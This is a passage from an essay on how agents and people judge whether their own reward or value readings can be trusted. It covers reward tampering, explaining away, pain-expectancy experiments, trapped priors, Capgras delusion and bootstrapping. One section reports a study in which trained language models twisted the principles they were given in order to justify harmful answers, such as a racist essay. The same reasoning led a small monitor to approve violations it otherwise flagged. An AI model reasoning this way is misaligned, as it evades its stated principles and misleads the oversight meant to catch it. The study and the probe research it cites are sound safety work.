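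The method also needs some genuine readings to start from. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving *C* from *B* in a few states where the designer is sure that the sensor is sound, and in their toy world two well-chosen states were enough. They feared that the alternative, having the designer specify how the sensor distorts reward in each state, would usually be too hard. Either way, someone outside the agent must first judge what is genuine. The proof covers only a single action and a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter left open how well it holds when *B* and *C* match only approximately.

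### Explaining a reading away

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, apply the evidential view to people and let the agent question a reading afterwards. Their example is a first taste of escamoles, a Mexican dish. You enjoy it, and take that as evidence that you value escamoles. Then someone tells you that they are ant larvae, and you take your disgust as evidence that you don't value them. On reflection, you realise you have a built-in aversion to putting insects in your mouth. You would have felt disgusted whether or not you valued the dish, so you partly reverse the second update.

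Statisticians call this step *explaining away*. Lorell illustrates it with a wet pavement that either rain or a randomly timed sprinkler could have caused. Suppose each happens on three nights in ten. Seeing the wet pavement raises the probability of rain from 0.3 to about 0.59. If you then learn that the sprinkler was on, it falls back to 0.3, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. Lorell applies the same reasoning to a sadist who would rather not hurt people. If he is sure that he is wired to enjoy causing pain, his pleasure is only weak evidence that he values causing it.

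Their sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), applies this to drugs. If half of a television screen suddenly turned blue, you would think the set had broken, not that half of the object on screen had become a blue square. Wentworth and Lorell think people treat a drug rush similarly. Because people know that drugs commonly disturb reward, they attribute the rush to the drug rather than to a change in their values.

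Because the viewer had already seen how televisions break, she had more reason to blame the set when the screen turned blue. Similarly, a child who has felt her caregiver's hands after he scraped ice off the car can discount his cold touch on a frosty morning. But if she simply wants him to be fond of her, she can make the same kind of argument with any excuse.

### Disputes about what counts as a hack

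Two critics doubted that people can separate good signals from hacked ones this neatly. Eli, who commented on the first essay, considered someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless when ill. That person could say the illness had disturbed their reward signals, or that they value singing-while-healthy, in which case nothing is wrong with the signals. Both descriptions fit all the data, so Eli thought two people who disagreed about them could never settle the matter. He thought people really do disagree this way, for example about whether enjoying pornography expresses a person's values or results from an artificial stimulus hijacking them.

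Eli thought the television analogy doesn't help because, in Wentworth and Lorell's version, a computer generated the object and no real one exists off screen. Nothing then determines whether the blue half is a fault or part of the picture. He also described a loop in which people's beliefs about their values can affect what they find rewarding, so adopting a belief can help make it true. To that extent, they are choosing their values rather than discovering them. He acknowledged a weakness in his argument, since a person's choice between the two descriptions may itself depend on their values, and therefore on past rewards.

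Wentworth and Lorell replied that uncertainty of this kind is ordinary. Many useful models contain a latent variable, a quantity that is inferred rather than observed directly, such as the temperature of a gas, which can be inferred from the speeds of its particles. Even someone who knew the speed of every particle would be slightly uncertain about the temperature in the model, but the temperature would still be useful for prediction. If two people receive similar rewards but come to different views of their values, the difference must come from their prior beliefs.

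The reply shows that uncertain values can still be worth reasoning about, but the uncertainty about the gas is much milder than the kind Eli described. The temperature estimate is typically off by about 8 per cent with a hundred particles, and by less than a tenth of a per cent with a million. But more rewards of the same sort would not bring Eli's two people any closer to agreement if both descriptions predict those rewards equally well.

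The child is better off in one respect, because whether her caregiver is fond of her is a fact about him that she can be right or wrong about. She could in principle get evidence about it from his diary or his friends. But in practice she can still have Eli's problem if her readings could mean either that he is cold or that the cue is misleading.

In Wentworth and Lorell's account, a person recognises that a drug is distorting the signal and rejects the craving for that reason. Byrnes objects that the rejection can come first and produce the belief that the drug is distorting the signal. He points out that some people on a drug will say that they love it, while others will say that it is hacking their reward system. He attributes the difference to whether the thought of themselves pursuing the drug feels good or bad. Someone who finds that thought unpleasant, perhaps because of what other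 people would think, comes to see the craving as an intrusion.

He gives the example of an allergy pill that makes you tired. At first you may blame the pill, but as you get more tired you may say that you don't care about finishing your work and just want to go to bed. The pill is still causing the tiredness, but you have stopped treating the tiredness as a disturbance and started treating it as what you want.

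Wentworth and Lorell found this mostly compatible with their view, since a person's model of the world includes a model of themselves, and pursuing a drug can bring different rewards from the drug itself. Their response does not refute Byrnes's main point. "The drug is hacking me" is true of many drugs, but a person may believe it because it is the more flattering description. If so, they would believe it just as readily of a genuine feeling. The child has a similar choice between "he doesn't care" and "my skin must be numb", and the second is much more welcome.

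A reader of the second essay extended the worry by imagining someone who loses all their reward signals and has to program new ones. Wentworth and Lorell's side answered that the person could restore the signals from remembered values, as an engineer might rebuild a lost database from a temporary copy, and that this would be a rare exception. But any mistake in the remembered values would then become part of the new ground truth.

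### Three cold mornings

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much difference an excuse can make. Suppose the child is 95 per cent sure that her caregiver cares about her, and 90 per cent sure that her touch cue is genuine. Whether he cares and whether the cue is genuine are independent, and neither changes over time. If the cue is genuine, it reads cold for 5 per cent of a caring person's touches and 95 per cent of an uncaring person's. If it is broken, it reads cold half the time, whether or not he cares.

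One morning his touch reads cold. She has four possibilities to weigh:

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of a cold reading | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cared for, cue genuine | 0.855 | 0.05 | 0.04275 |
| Cared for, cue broken | 0.095 | 0.5 | 0.04750 |
| Not cared for, cue genuine | 0.045 | 0.95 | 0.04275 |
| Not cared for, cue broken | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.00250 |

The products add up to 0.1355, and the two for the cases in which he cares add up to 0.09025, so her new probability that he cares is 0.09025 / 0.1355, or about 0.67. She also now thinks it 37 per cent likely that the cue is broken, up from 10 per cent. Some of this is legitimate explaining away, since a broken cue would account for the cold reading fairly well.

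The excuse that the cue is broken weakens if the readings stay cold for several mornings, because a broken cue should read warm about half the time. Her belief that he cares falls to about 0.38 after the second cold reading and 0.23 after the third.

Now suppose that, after the first cold reading, she raises her estimate of the chance that a broken cue would read cold from 0.5 to 0.95. She changes nothing else and still follows Bayes' rule correctly.

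| Cold readings | Belief that he cares, original account | Belief that he cares, revised account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.66 |

With the revised account, her belief never falls below about 0.655, even after a thousand cold mornings. Cold readings can rule out the possibility that he cares and the cue works. The other three possibilities now predict cold readings equally well, so their relative probabilities stay where her prior beliefs put them, at 0.095 for being cared for and 0.05 for not. Changing one number was enough to produce this situation, which is the one Eli described.

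### Judging readings by whether they fit

An agent could reject readings that seem too far from what it already believes, without any account of how its cue fails. This gate moves with the detector's estimate, unlike the fixed gates in Byrnes's account of the brain. Suppose the child rates her caregiver's affection at 8 out of 10 and accepts only readings within 3 points of her estimate. The cue measures his affection accurately, and she corrects a tenth of the error each time.

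The gate lets her correct a modest mistake but not a serious one. If his true affection is 6, the first reading is 2 points from her estimate of 8, and the gate accepts it. Her estimate falls to 7.8, then to 7.62, and reaches about 6.7 after ten readings. If his true affection is 2, each reading is 6 points from her estimate, so the gate rejects every one and her estimate stays at 8.

How fast his affection changes also matters. If it falls from 8 to 2 by 0.1 points between readings, her estimate lags by at most a point and follows it all the way down. If it falls by 0.4 points each time, the lag passes 3 points at the fourteenth reading. The gate then shuts, and her estimate stays at about 5.5 while his affection continues falling to 2.

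Engineers have the same problem when they track aircraft and spacecraft. The standard tool, a Kalman filter, keeps a running estimate of a quantity such as position, along with the estimate's uncertainty. It predicts each measurement, then corrects the estimate by part of the difference between the measurement and the prediction. Because sensors sometimes give badly wrong readings, engineers often add a validation gate, which discards any measurement too far from the prediction relative to the expected scatter. If the estimate is badly wrong and its calculated uncertainty is too low, the gate can discard the correct measurements that would have fixed it.

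Checking the accepted measurements may not reveal this. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) notes that nearly all the usual checks on a filter use only measurements that have passed the gate. It proves that gating makes the differences between prediction and measurement look smaller than they should, even if every assumption behind the filter holds. For example, for a single quantity with a bell-shaped distribution and a gate at two standard deviations, the variance of the accepted differences is only about 77 per cent of its true value. Likewise, if the child reviewed only the touches she had believed, they would all roughly match what she already thought.

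Unlike the child's fixed limit, a well-built filter's gate widens as it rejects measurements, because its uncertainty grows, so it can eventually accept readings like those it rejected. If she widened her limit by half a point after every rejection, she would accept a reading of 2 on the seventh morning. This depends on the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty being accurate. NASA (2020) advises engineers to keep an accurate estimate of the filter's likely errors, partly because the filter uses it to determine which measurements to reject.

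Engineers can also reduce the influence of a suspicious measurement instead of discarding it. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) describes a filter that does this by treating some surprising measurements as noisier than usual. A simple version for the child would divide her learning rate by four when a reading is twice as far away as her limit, by nine when it is three times as far, and so on. The first reading of 2 would then lower her estimate from 8 to 7.85. After sixteen such readings, it would be about 4.8, close enough for her to learn at the normal rate. But sixteen fake readings would move her estimate just as far.

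### When an excuse is legitimate

In the example of the cold mornings, the child used the same formula with both accounts of a broken cue. Her second account might have been right, since some kinds of damage could make every touch feel cold. The trouble was that she adopted it after seeing the reading she needed to explain away.

If she had believed all along that a broken cue nearly always reads cold, her belief would have stopped at the same 0.655, but she would not have been rationalizing. She would also have had to accept that a broken cue reads warm only 5 per cent of the time, so a single warm touch on the first morning would have cut her probability that the cue was broken from 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

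The child who revises her account never takes that risk, because she revises it only if the first touch is cold. A warm touch would have raised her belief to about 0.995 under the original account, but the cold touch lowered it only to 0.74 under the revised one. By her original numbers, the chance of a cold reading was 0.1355, so her expected belief after the reading was about 0.96, although she started at 0.95. If she had fixed either account beforehand, her expected belief would have been exactly 0.95. Everitt and Hutter's constraint forbids an agent from taking actions that shift its expected beliefs in this way. They did not apply it to interpretation, but the same equation can be used to identify a person who keeps an excuse ready for only one result.

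She has to fix in advance how the cue can fail and what it would read if it did, but she can find out afterwards whether it failed on a particular morning. Someone who sees a wet pavement may learn later that a sprinkler ran last night, as long as they already knew that sprinklers wet pavements. Similarly, the child can see the ice scraper on the car seat after the cold touch and fairly discount the touch.

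Sometimes she will discover a kind of failure she had never thought of. She can still use it to excuse a reading if she tests it on something other than that reading. If she suspects her skin has gone numb, she can check whether her grandmother's hand feels cold too. If it feels warm, she should give up the excuse.

An account fixed in advance can still be wrong. The child sets the three-point gate before any reading arrives, but it still keeps her from correcting a wrong belief because it measures every reading against that belief. Her wishes can also shape an account long before she needs it. If she decided at five that he hides his affection, she can use that to explain every cold morning at fifteen without changing any numbers.

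## Evidence that beliefs bend the readings meant to correct them

A child who explains away cold touches still feels the cold, so she may remember it and change her mind when her excuses stop seeming plausible. But her belief could also act earlier, by making the hand feel warmer than it is. She would then remember a series of fairly warm touches and have no reason to reconsider her belief.

The relevant studies test only parts of a re-anchoring system. Their subjects are people rating pain, patients with a rare delusion, and language models whose instructions conflict with their training.

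### Feeling the pain you expect

In *Behavioural and neural evidence for self-reinforcing expectancy effects on pain*, Jepma, Koban and colleagues (2018) studied why people keep expecting pain that doesn't come. In two experiments, volunteers first learned to associate some symbols with high heat and others with low heat by seeing them with pictures of thermometers. They then repeatedly saw a symbol, rated the pain they expected, received a burst of painful but harmless heat from a metal plate on the arm or leg, and rated the pain they felt. Nobody told them that the symbols were unrelated to the actual temperature. According to AAU's *The More Pain You Expect, The More You Feel*, a university news release, 34 people did this in a brain scanner for an hour, and the hottest setting felt about like holding a hot cup of coffee.

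The volunteers reported more pain after a high-pain symbol, regardless of how much heat they got. Higher reported pain in turn predicted higher expectations later. Pain-related brain activity shifted in the same direction as the ratings, which suggests that people weren't only making their answers match their predictions.

Participants also learned unevenly. After a high-pain symbol, they changed their expectations more when the heat hurt more than expected than when it hurt less. After a low-pain symbol, the reverse was true. In the University of Amsterdam's *expectations influence both pain perception and learning about pain* (2018), Jepma gives the example of someone who expects walking to hurt after an operation and may treat a painless walk as a coincidence instead of a sign of recovery. The patient feels that the walk is painless but discounts it. The experiments therefore found both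 failures in the same people, whose expectations changed both the pain they felt and how much they learned from it.

Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Confirmation Bias Is Generalizable Across Pain, Negative Emotion, and Cognitive Effort*, express the change in the pain itself as a weighted average:

felt reading = (1 − *w*) × true reading + *w* × expectation

If *w* is 0, people feel the heat as it is. If *w* is 1, they feel only what they expect.

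*Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, estimated *w* in a study of 111 people, this time without thermometer training. Before each trial, participants saw ten dots that they believed were ratings from ten earlier participants, but a computer had placed the dots at random around a high or low value. The participants then felt heat of 48 to 50 °C on the forearm, watched a video of somebody else in pain, or mentally rotated shapes and rated the effort.

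The dots shifted the ratings in all three tasks. On average, *w* was 0.21 for the participants' own pain, 0.16 for other people's pain and 0.22 for effort, so the ratings depended much more on what actually happened than on what participants expected. The effect of the dots faded a little over three days but remained substantial, and participants again learned more from results that agreed with the cue. Participants whose ratings of their own pain followed the dots more closely also tended to be swayed more when they rated other people's pain. However, the dots looked like other people's ratings, so some participants may have used them as a guide to the scale without feeling anything different.

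The videos are the closest of these tasks to the child's situation, since she also has to judge what someone else is feeling. If her aunt keeps telling her that her caregiver adores her, she may see slightly more affection in his face than is there. The belief may also change how his touch feels to her. Expectation altered even the pain of a hot metal plate, although heat on the skin had looked like one of her safest cues. It may not affect the feel of a hand on the shoulder in the same way, but we shouldn't assume it has no effect.

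Suppose her detector rates his affection at 0.8 and his touch should give a reading of 0.2. If *w* is 0.21, the touch will feel like 0.33. With a learning rate of 0.1, her estimate falls to 0.753 instead of 0.74. If she also learns half as fast from readings that contradict her belief, it falls only to 0.776, a drop about 40 per cent as large as it should have been.

Altered readings don't prevent correction by themselves. Subtracting the expectation from both sides of the formula gives:

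felt reading − expectation = (1 − *w*) × (true reading − expectation)

The error shrinks but keeps its direction as long as *w* is below 1, so a cold touch still feels colder than she expected and still lowers her estimate. When Jepma and colleagues fitted computer models to their data, they needed both altered pain and uneven learning to explain how expectations sustained themselves.

The kind of expectation may also determine which failure occurs. Necka, Akintola and colleagues (2025), in *Isolating Brain Mechanisms of Expectancy Effects on Pain*, gave 40 volunteers painful heat, combining cues that predicted high or low pain with either an inert "painkilling" cream or a control cream. Neuroscience News' *What You Expect Shapes How Much Pain You Feel* reports that cues and placebo treatment both reduced pain, but that only the cues altered a brain marker of pain. The placebo affected areas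 associated with evaluation and meaning. These results are consistent with cues changing the reading and beliefs about treatment changing how people interpret it, but the scans can't establish this because brain areas have many functions.

### People who catch a misleading cue

People seem better at correcting themselves in a different set of pain experiments. In *Dynamic learning of the meaning of information changes pain perception*, Hird, Charalambous and colleagues (2025) analysed data from two groups, of 31 and 30 people, who received electric pulses to the hand. Before each pulse, a screen showed a number from 2 to 8. The experimenters said this number always gave the pulse's strength, but half of the 2s and 8s were false.

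In the model that best fitted the pain ratings, participants revised their idea of what each number meant as they felt more pulses. In a version with a separate learning rate for each person, the average rate was 0.14. One participant hardly revised their idea of the numbers at all, while another soon stopped relying on the numbers. So people can learn that a cue is misleading even when an authority has vouched for it.

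This contradicts Jepma and colleagues less than it seems to. Hird and colleagues didn't test a model with different learning rates for confirming and contradicting pulses. Their models also assumed that people learn from the actual strength of the pulse, whereas in Jepma's account they learn from how it felt. The false numbers were often far off, and Hird and colleagues suggest that people may not revise their beliefs when the errors are smaller. If so, the child would soon notice a caregiver who shoved her, but might never correct her opinion of one whose touch was always a little cooler than she expected.

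### Trapped priors

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has popularized a more extreme possibility, the *trapped prior*. A *prior* is what someone believes before new evidence arrives, and it is trapped when it is so strong that the person experiences contrary evidence as confirming it.

Alexander's main example is a man with a phobia of dogs whose therapist locks him in a room with a friendly Rottweiler. The dog wags its tail or licks his face, but the man sees a playful pounce as a lunge, hears a whine as a growl, and leaves more afraid than before. Alexander attributes this to the way perception combines raw experience with expectation. He argues that if the expectation is strong enough, the man will perceive even a calm dog as terrifying, and a million good encounters would only deepen his fear.

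The weighted average can't produce this result, because it always puts the felt reading between the true reading and the expectation. A calm dog might seem nearly as dangerous as the man expected, but never more dangerous. His fear could fall very slowly, or stay the same if *w* were 1, but something else has to make it rise.

Alexander's essay describes a likely example. Some patients who fear dogs know that the dog won't hurt them, but they also know that they will have a panic attack, and they do. The panic is a real and horrible experience near a dog, not a misperception, and the brain may learn from it as it would from a bite. Here the belief causes a new reading rather than altering or discounting an existing one. Something similar could happen to a child who expects her caregiver to be rough. If she stiffens when he hugs her, the hug will be uncomfortable, which will seem to confirm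 her expectation.

Strong emotion may strengthen this effect. Alexander draws on a proposal that when an experience is intolerable, the brain gives less weight to the raw evidence and more to what it already expects. In the formula, fear would raise *w*, so a frightened child would learn least from her caregiver's kindness.

He extends the idea to politics, citing a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies with opposite conclusions. The experimenters had made the studies about equally good, and swapped their conclusions for some readers. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the study favouring capital punishment at about +2 and the other at about −2. Opponents did the reverse to a slightly smaller degree. Both sides said afterwards that they were more certain than before. The readers seem to have discounted the study they disagreed with,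 because they saw the same words and disagreed about how good the research was. The experiment doesn't show that a belief can make someone perceive the opposite of what is there.

Alexander also thinks a trapped belief is probably trapped only relative to the evidence a person is likely to meet, and that overwhelming evidence could still shift it. His account of treatment supports this. A therapist can cure a fear that the Rottweiler alone made worse by starting with pictures of dogs, moving on to a puppy in a cage, and gradually working up to the Rottweiler. Each step frightens the patient so little that he can notice nothing bad happened. The pain experiments likewise found beliefs that resisted correction for days, but the effects weakened slightly and the actual heat always had more influence than the beliefs did. This is evidence that beliefs can be hard to correct, but not that they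 can make all evidence seem to confirm them.

### The wife who must be an impostor

A person with Capgras delusion believes that an identical or nearly identical impostor has replaced someone they know, often a partner or relative. The delusion can follow brain damage or occur in psychiatric illness. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* notes that most reports describe a single patient because the delusion is rare.

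The best-known explanation of Capgras delusion began with the opposite condition, prosopagnosia. People with prosopagnosia can't tell whose face they are looking at, but some sweat very slightly more when the face is familiar. Researchers detect this as a rise in *skin conductance*, the ease with which a small current passes through the skin. This response suggests that the brain has two routes for recognizing a face, one that identifies the person and one that produces an emotional response. Ellis and Young proposed that in Capgras delusion the first route works and the second doesn't. *Levels and kinds of explanation* calls their idea a breakthrough in explaining the delusion.

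Their theory predicted that Capgras patients would lack the usual skin response to familiar faces, and Ellis and colleagues later confirmed this. Healthy people's responses are less clear-cut than the theory suggests. *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome* reports that loved ones' faces produce a larger bodily response than other well-known faces, but that famous faces also produce a larger response than strangers' faces. A patient who doubts only his wife may therefore have a broader recognition problem that nobody has tested for. Researchers have had little chance to find out because there are so few patients to study.

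If Ellis and Young are right, the patient is in much the same position as someone whose touch cue has failed. He sees his wife and expects a feeling of warmth, but it doesn't come. His own response is broken, but he treats the missing feeling as good evidence and concludes that the woman is someone else. His belief about his wife doesn't change, because he thinks she wasn't there. The child could protect her belief in a milder way by deciding that her caregiver "wasn't himself" when he shouted at her. She would have heard the shout correctly but, in effect, attributed it to someone else.

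A missing response doesn't explain why the patient believes something so improbable. He could have concluded that he was ill, or had fallen out of love. Some theorists therefore propose a second fault, in the ability to reject implausible ideas. *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* instead proposes that the mind keeps something like a file on each person we know, and that the delusion comes from errors in managing these files. On that account, the patient need not be reasoning from an odd feeling.

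Other cases are hard to explain with a theory based only on faces. *Capgras delusion for animals and inanimate objects in Parkinson's Disease* describes patients who believe that impostors or duplicates have replaced animals or objects. Capgras delusion is a plausible example of someone misjudging a reading, but it is uncertain whether the reading causes the delusion.

### Whether reward can train a belief

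Hardly anyone wants their spouse to be an impostor, but the child badly wants her caregiver to love her. Alexander excludes this self-serving bias from his account of trapped priors, but offers a separate explanation for it in Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*.

Alexander starts with someone who visits lion country and gets mauled. Reinforcement learning should make that person less likely to plan another visit. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, so if the same learning shaped vision, the person would learn not to recognize lions, and a lion would eat them. He therefore suggests that the brain lets pleasure and pain train what people do, while protecting the parts that work out what is true.

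The division is less clear when finding something out requires an action. A person who suspects that they are behind on their taxes has to open their budgeting program to check, and opening it feels bad. Alexander speculates that thinking about taxes or politics may rely partly on circuits that reward can train. Even if reward had only 5 per cent of the control over such thinking, it could teach people not to check, and with complete control it could teach them that their taxes were done, whatever letters the tax office sent.

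Some readers thought Alexander had misunderstood reinforcement learning. One argued that a well-designed learner should form accurate beliefs, since running from a lion is better than staying, and the learner can choose well only if it knows the lion is there. Alexander replied with an example from his own diet. Walking through the kitchen of friends who often had brownies, he found himself glancing at the edge of the counter while avoiding the part where the brownies were most likely to be.

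He also answered the argument that vision stays accurate because false beliefs do harm in the long run. In his example, he buys Bitcoin and checks the price every day, but never sells, so no payout ever tests what he saw. A green arrow makes him feel clever and a red one makes him feel stupid, yet he doesn't start seeing red arrows as green. Something other than eventual punishment must be protecting his vision, although he allows that a brain might be unable to change the arrow's colour without damaging the rest of its vision.

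In a reply collected in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Byrnes suggested that this protection might be a separate reward signal for a brain region involved in recognizing objects. He thinks this signal rises when something scary or exciting happens, so the region is rewarded for noticing a lion. Deciding to open an email depends on other regions, which learn from the main signal of whether life is going well. He was unsure of the details.

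His broader counter-argument is that prediction, not pleasure, shapes the brain's model of the world. How much protection prediction gives depends on what the belief predicts. If the child believes that her caregiver is gentle, she will expect him to speak softly, and a shout will immediately count against the belief. But the belief that he loves her deep down predicts almost nothing about the next ten seconds, so it could survive years of shouting without clearly being contradicted.

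Reward can also influence which evidence the child's predictions have to fit. If she dwells on his kindnesses because that feels better, her predictions will be based on a biased sample, even if the process that produces them is sound. Neither Alexander nor Byrnes tested his proposal in an experiment. They disagree less than it first appears, since both think that reward strongly affects where people look but has little effect on what they see. An excuse is a harder case, because reward could plausibly train the child to search for one, but whether she finds it convincing should depend on what else she knows.

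### Language models that reinterpret their instructions

Researchers can train a preference into a language model and then watch how it reasons when asked to act against that preference. Howe and Carroll (2025) did this with a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They looked for rationalization, which they call *motivated reasoning*.

The researchers trained models to have five tendencies. One was to comply with harmful requests, drawn from a set of 300. The others were to favour safe choices, risky choices, immediate rewards and delayed rewards. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every question, and the training pushed it towards the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest. The score depended on the answer and on whether the format was correct, not on the quality of the reasoning.

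Howe and Carroll then gave each model new questions, about 60 per setting, and a "constitution", a list of principles that opposed its training. For instance, a model that had learned to choose immediate rewards received principles favouring long-term benefit. They asked each model to work through its constitution in writing before answering.

As training progressed, the models followed the principles less in all five settings, and in their written reasoning they increasingly twisted the principles to fit the answer. One model defended writing a racist essay by arguing that it would anger people, raise awareness and so help combat racism. Another took a smaller immediate reward and played down the larger one, saying it might not even need the larger reward in a year.

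Howe and Carroll measured the change by having a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them also scored 50 examples by hand. The two sets of scores matched exactly in 27 cases and differed by no more than one point in 46. The average score for motivated reasoning rose steadily during training.

The constitution is a set of instructions, not a reading, and nothing in the experiment allowed it to correct the models' training. The result therefore concerns only how the models interpreted a standard. They were given the right words but found a meaning that allowed the answer they had learned to give. The child does the same if she accepts that loving people are kind and then decides that shouting is a kind of kindness.

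The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once and so could give no error bars. In the main version, except for the harmful requests, they asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it considered the principles, which may have encouraged it to defend that answer. When they simply told it to follow the principles, it generally obeyed them more often, but in most settings obedience still declined with training. They also trained only on examples that conflicted with the principles, which they doubt a leading developer would do.

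*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) tests a range of language models for the same behaviour, without first training them to favour a particular answer. It repeats experiments designed for people.

Howe and Carroll asked an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct to monitor whether each answer followed the principles. Their most worrying result is that the monitor sometimes correctly reported a violation when it saw only the principles and the answer, but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning, which argued for the wrong conclusion. These cases became more common in every setting as training continued.

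The reasoning misled Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite much less often, in no more than two of about 60 cases. Running a large monitor on every case would be expensive, so a developer might have a small one check them first and pass on the doubtful ones. But the small monitor would not pass on a case if the argument had convinced it.

Howe and Carroll suggest inspecting a model's internal activity as well as its words. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) takes this approach, training probes to look for motivated reasoning in that activity before and after the model writes out its reasoning. A probe doesn't evaluate the written argument, so a persuasive argument can't mislead it as it could a monitor. But the probe is trained on examples, and somebody must first decide which of them contain motivated reasoning.

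## The regress of checks and whether it can be stopped

Someone who labels examples of motivated reasoning for a probe can mislabel them, so a careful developer would have a second person check the labels. The second person can also be wrong, and so can a third. The child has the same problem when she feels her grandmother's hand to find out whether her own skin is numb, because the test works only if the hand is warm. She could ask whether it is, but then she would be relying on the answer.

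She can stop at something she hasn't checked, go back to something she was already relying on, or keep checking forever. Ancient sceptics used these three options against anyone who claimed to have proved something. With a fixed gate, she stops at something unchecked, and the owls in prisms show what happens when the unchecked part is wrong. If she goes back, she uses her detector to justify the cue that is supposed to correct it. If she keeps checking forever, the reading never reaches her detector.

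Real agents stop checking when they are satisfied, which may happen sooner when they like the answer. Suppose half of a caregiver's genuine touches give a warm reading of 0.9 and half give a cold reading of 0.2. Each check wrongly rejects a genuine reading one time in five, independently of the others. The child checks a warm reading once, but checks a cold one five times and discards it if it fails any check. Then 80 per cent of the warm readings reach her detector but only 33 per cent of the cold ones, so the detector settles near 0.70 instead of the true average of 0.55. Although she uses the same check for both, the extra checks on cold readings make her less accurate.

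### The problem of the criterion

Philosophers know the general difficulty as the *problem of the criterion*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* derives it from two assumptions about any source of belief:

1. Nobody can know that a belief from the source is true without first knowing that the source is reliable.
2. Nobody can know that the source is reliable without first knowing that some of its beliefs are true.

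Anyone who accepts both assumptions can never get started. Adding a second source doesn't help, because the same assumptions apply to it, and a person with a limited number of sources must eventually reuse one. The child's sources are touch and her concept of her caregiver. To learn whether touch is a good guide to affection, she needs to know of some occasions when he was affectionate. Her concept of him could identify those occasions, but she trusts that concept because touch trained it.

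The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described two ways to break the circle. A *particularist* starts from things that people clearly know and uses them to judge any proposed criterion. If a criterion implies that I don't know I was alive yesterday, an example from the encyclopedia article *Epistemology, Circularity in*, the particularist concludes that the criterion is mistaken. A *methodist* starts from a criterion and accepts whatever follows from it.

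Re-anchoring is a methodist procedure that uses the cue as its criterion. A child who says "I know he loves me, so touch must be a poor guide" is reasoning as a particularist. This approach would help her reject a cue that made her devoted grandmother seem hateful. But it protects whichever beliefs she is surest of, and after years of rationalizing, those may include the one that most needs correcting.

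### Using a source to check itself

In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), the philosopher William Alston examined what happens when people accept the circle. He asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way, collecting many perceptual beliefs and counting how many are true, relies on perception to check them. If you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, I have to use my eyes to see whether you are right. A camera doesn't help, since somebody has to look at the photographs. Successful predictions based on perception don't help either, because we have to look to see whether they came true.

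Suppose the count shows that 97 per cent of the beliefs were true. Alston called the argument from this count to the reliability of perception *epistemically circular*. It isn't circular in the ordinary sense, because "perception is reliable" isn't one of its premises. But the person who gives the argument has to rely on perception to accept the premises, so they already treat the conclusion as true in practice.

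Alston thought such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose seeing a goldfinch is enough to justify believing it is there, provided there is no reason to doubt it. Then the premises are justified before anyone has asked whether perception is reliable, and they can support the claim that it is.

A critic might insist that seeing a bird isn't enough to justify believing it's there, and that you also need a justified belief that seeing is reliable. Alston replied that if seeing the bird needs the support of that belief, then the two together need another belief about how reliable the combination is, and so on. At some point a condition has to be enough by itself, and he saw no reason why seeing the bird couldn't be.

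Alston accepted that an epistemically circular argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts the source, since that person will doubt the premises too. He also accepted that nobody can give explicit reasons for everything they believe, including every principle they use in giving those reasons. He compared this to tying things down with rope, where you can secure any one thing you like but not every rope you use to do it.

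### A fuel gauge that always passes

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel gave an example that makes this kind of circularity look much worse. In Titelbaum's retelling in *Tell Me You Love Me*, a driver called Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows, although she has never checked whether it works. The gauge works perfectly. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. From the reading and this belief, she infers that the gauge is right. She does this on many days, with many different readings, never finds a mistake, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

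The procedure is called *bootstrapping*. Vogel used it to argue against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight and her gauge are both reliable, so a simple reliabilist has to accept that each of her daily beliefs is justified, and apparently that her conclusion is too, even though she never looked in the tank.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that many other theories have the same problem. It arises whenever a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable, as Alston's defence requires. Cohen's later work uses colour vision as an example. If a table looking red is enough to justify your belief that it is red, you could look round a room, note that every object is the colour it appears to be, and conclude that your eyes were right every time.

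Titelbaum tries to say exactly what is wrong with this. He calls an investigation of a claim *no-lose* if the person has no justification for the claim beforehand, knows that the investigation won't give her any justification for denying it, and knows that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it.

Titelbaum illustrates this with a king who has heard that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he hasn't. All the stories turn out to be true. Titelbaum thinks it absurd that the king could now be justified in believing the rumour, since he had arranged to hear the same sort of stories either way. A child who asks her caregiver whether he loves her, knowing that he would say yes regardless, is in the same position as the king.

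The idea that a test must be able to fail is much older than the Roxanne example. Titelbaum traces it back to Francis Bacon through Karl Popper, who held that a theory can be tested only if it could be shown false. The idea also fits the cold-mornings calculation, where the child could expect her confidence to rise only because she kept an excuse ready for one result.

### How a concept and a cue certify each other

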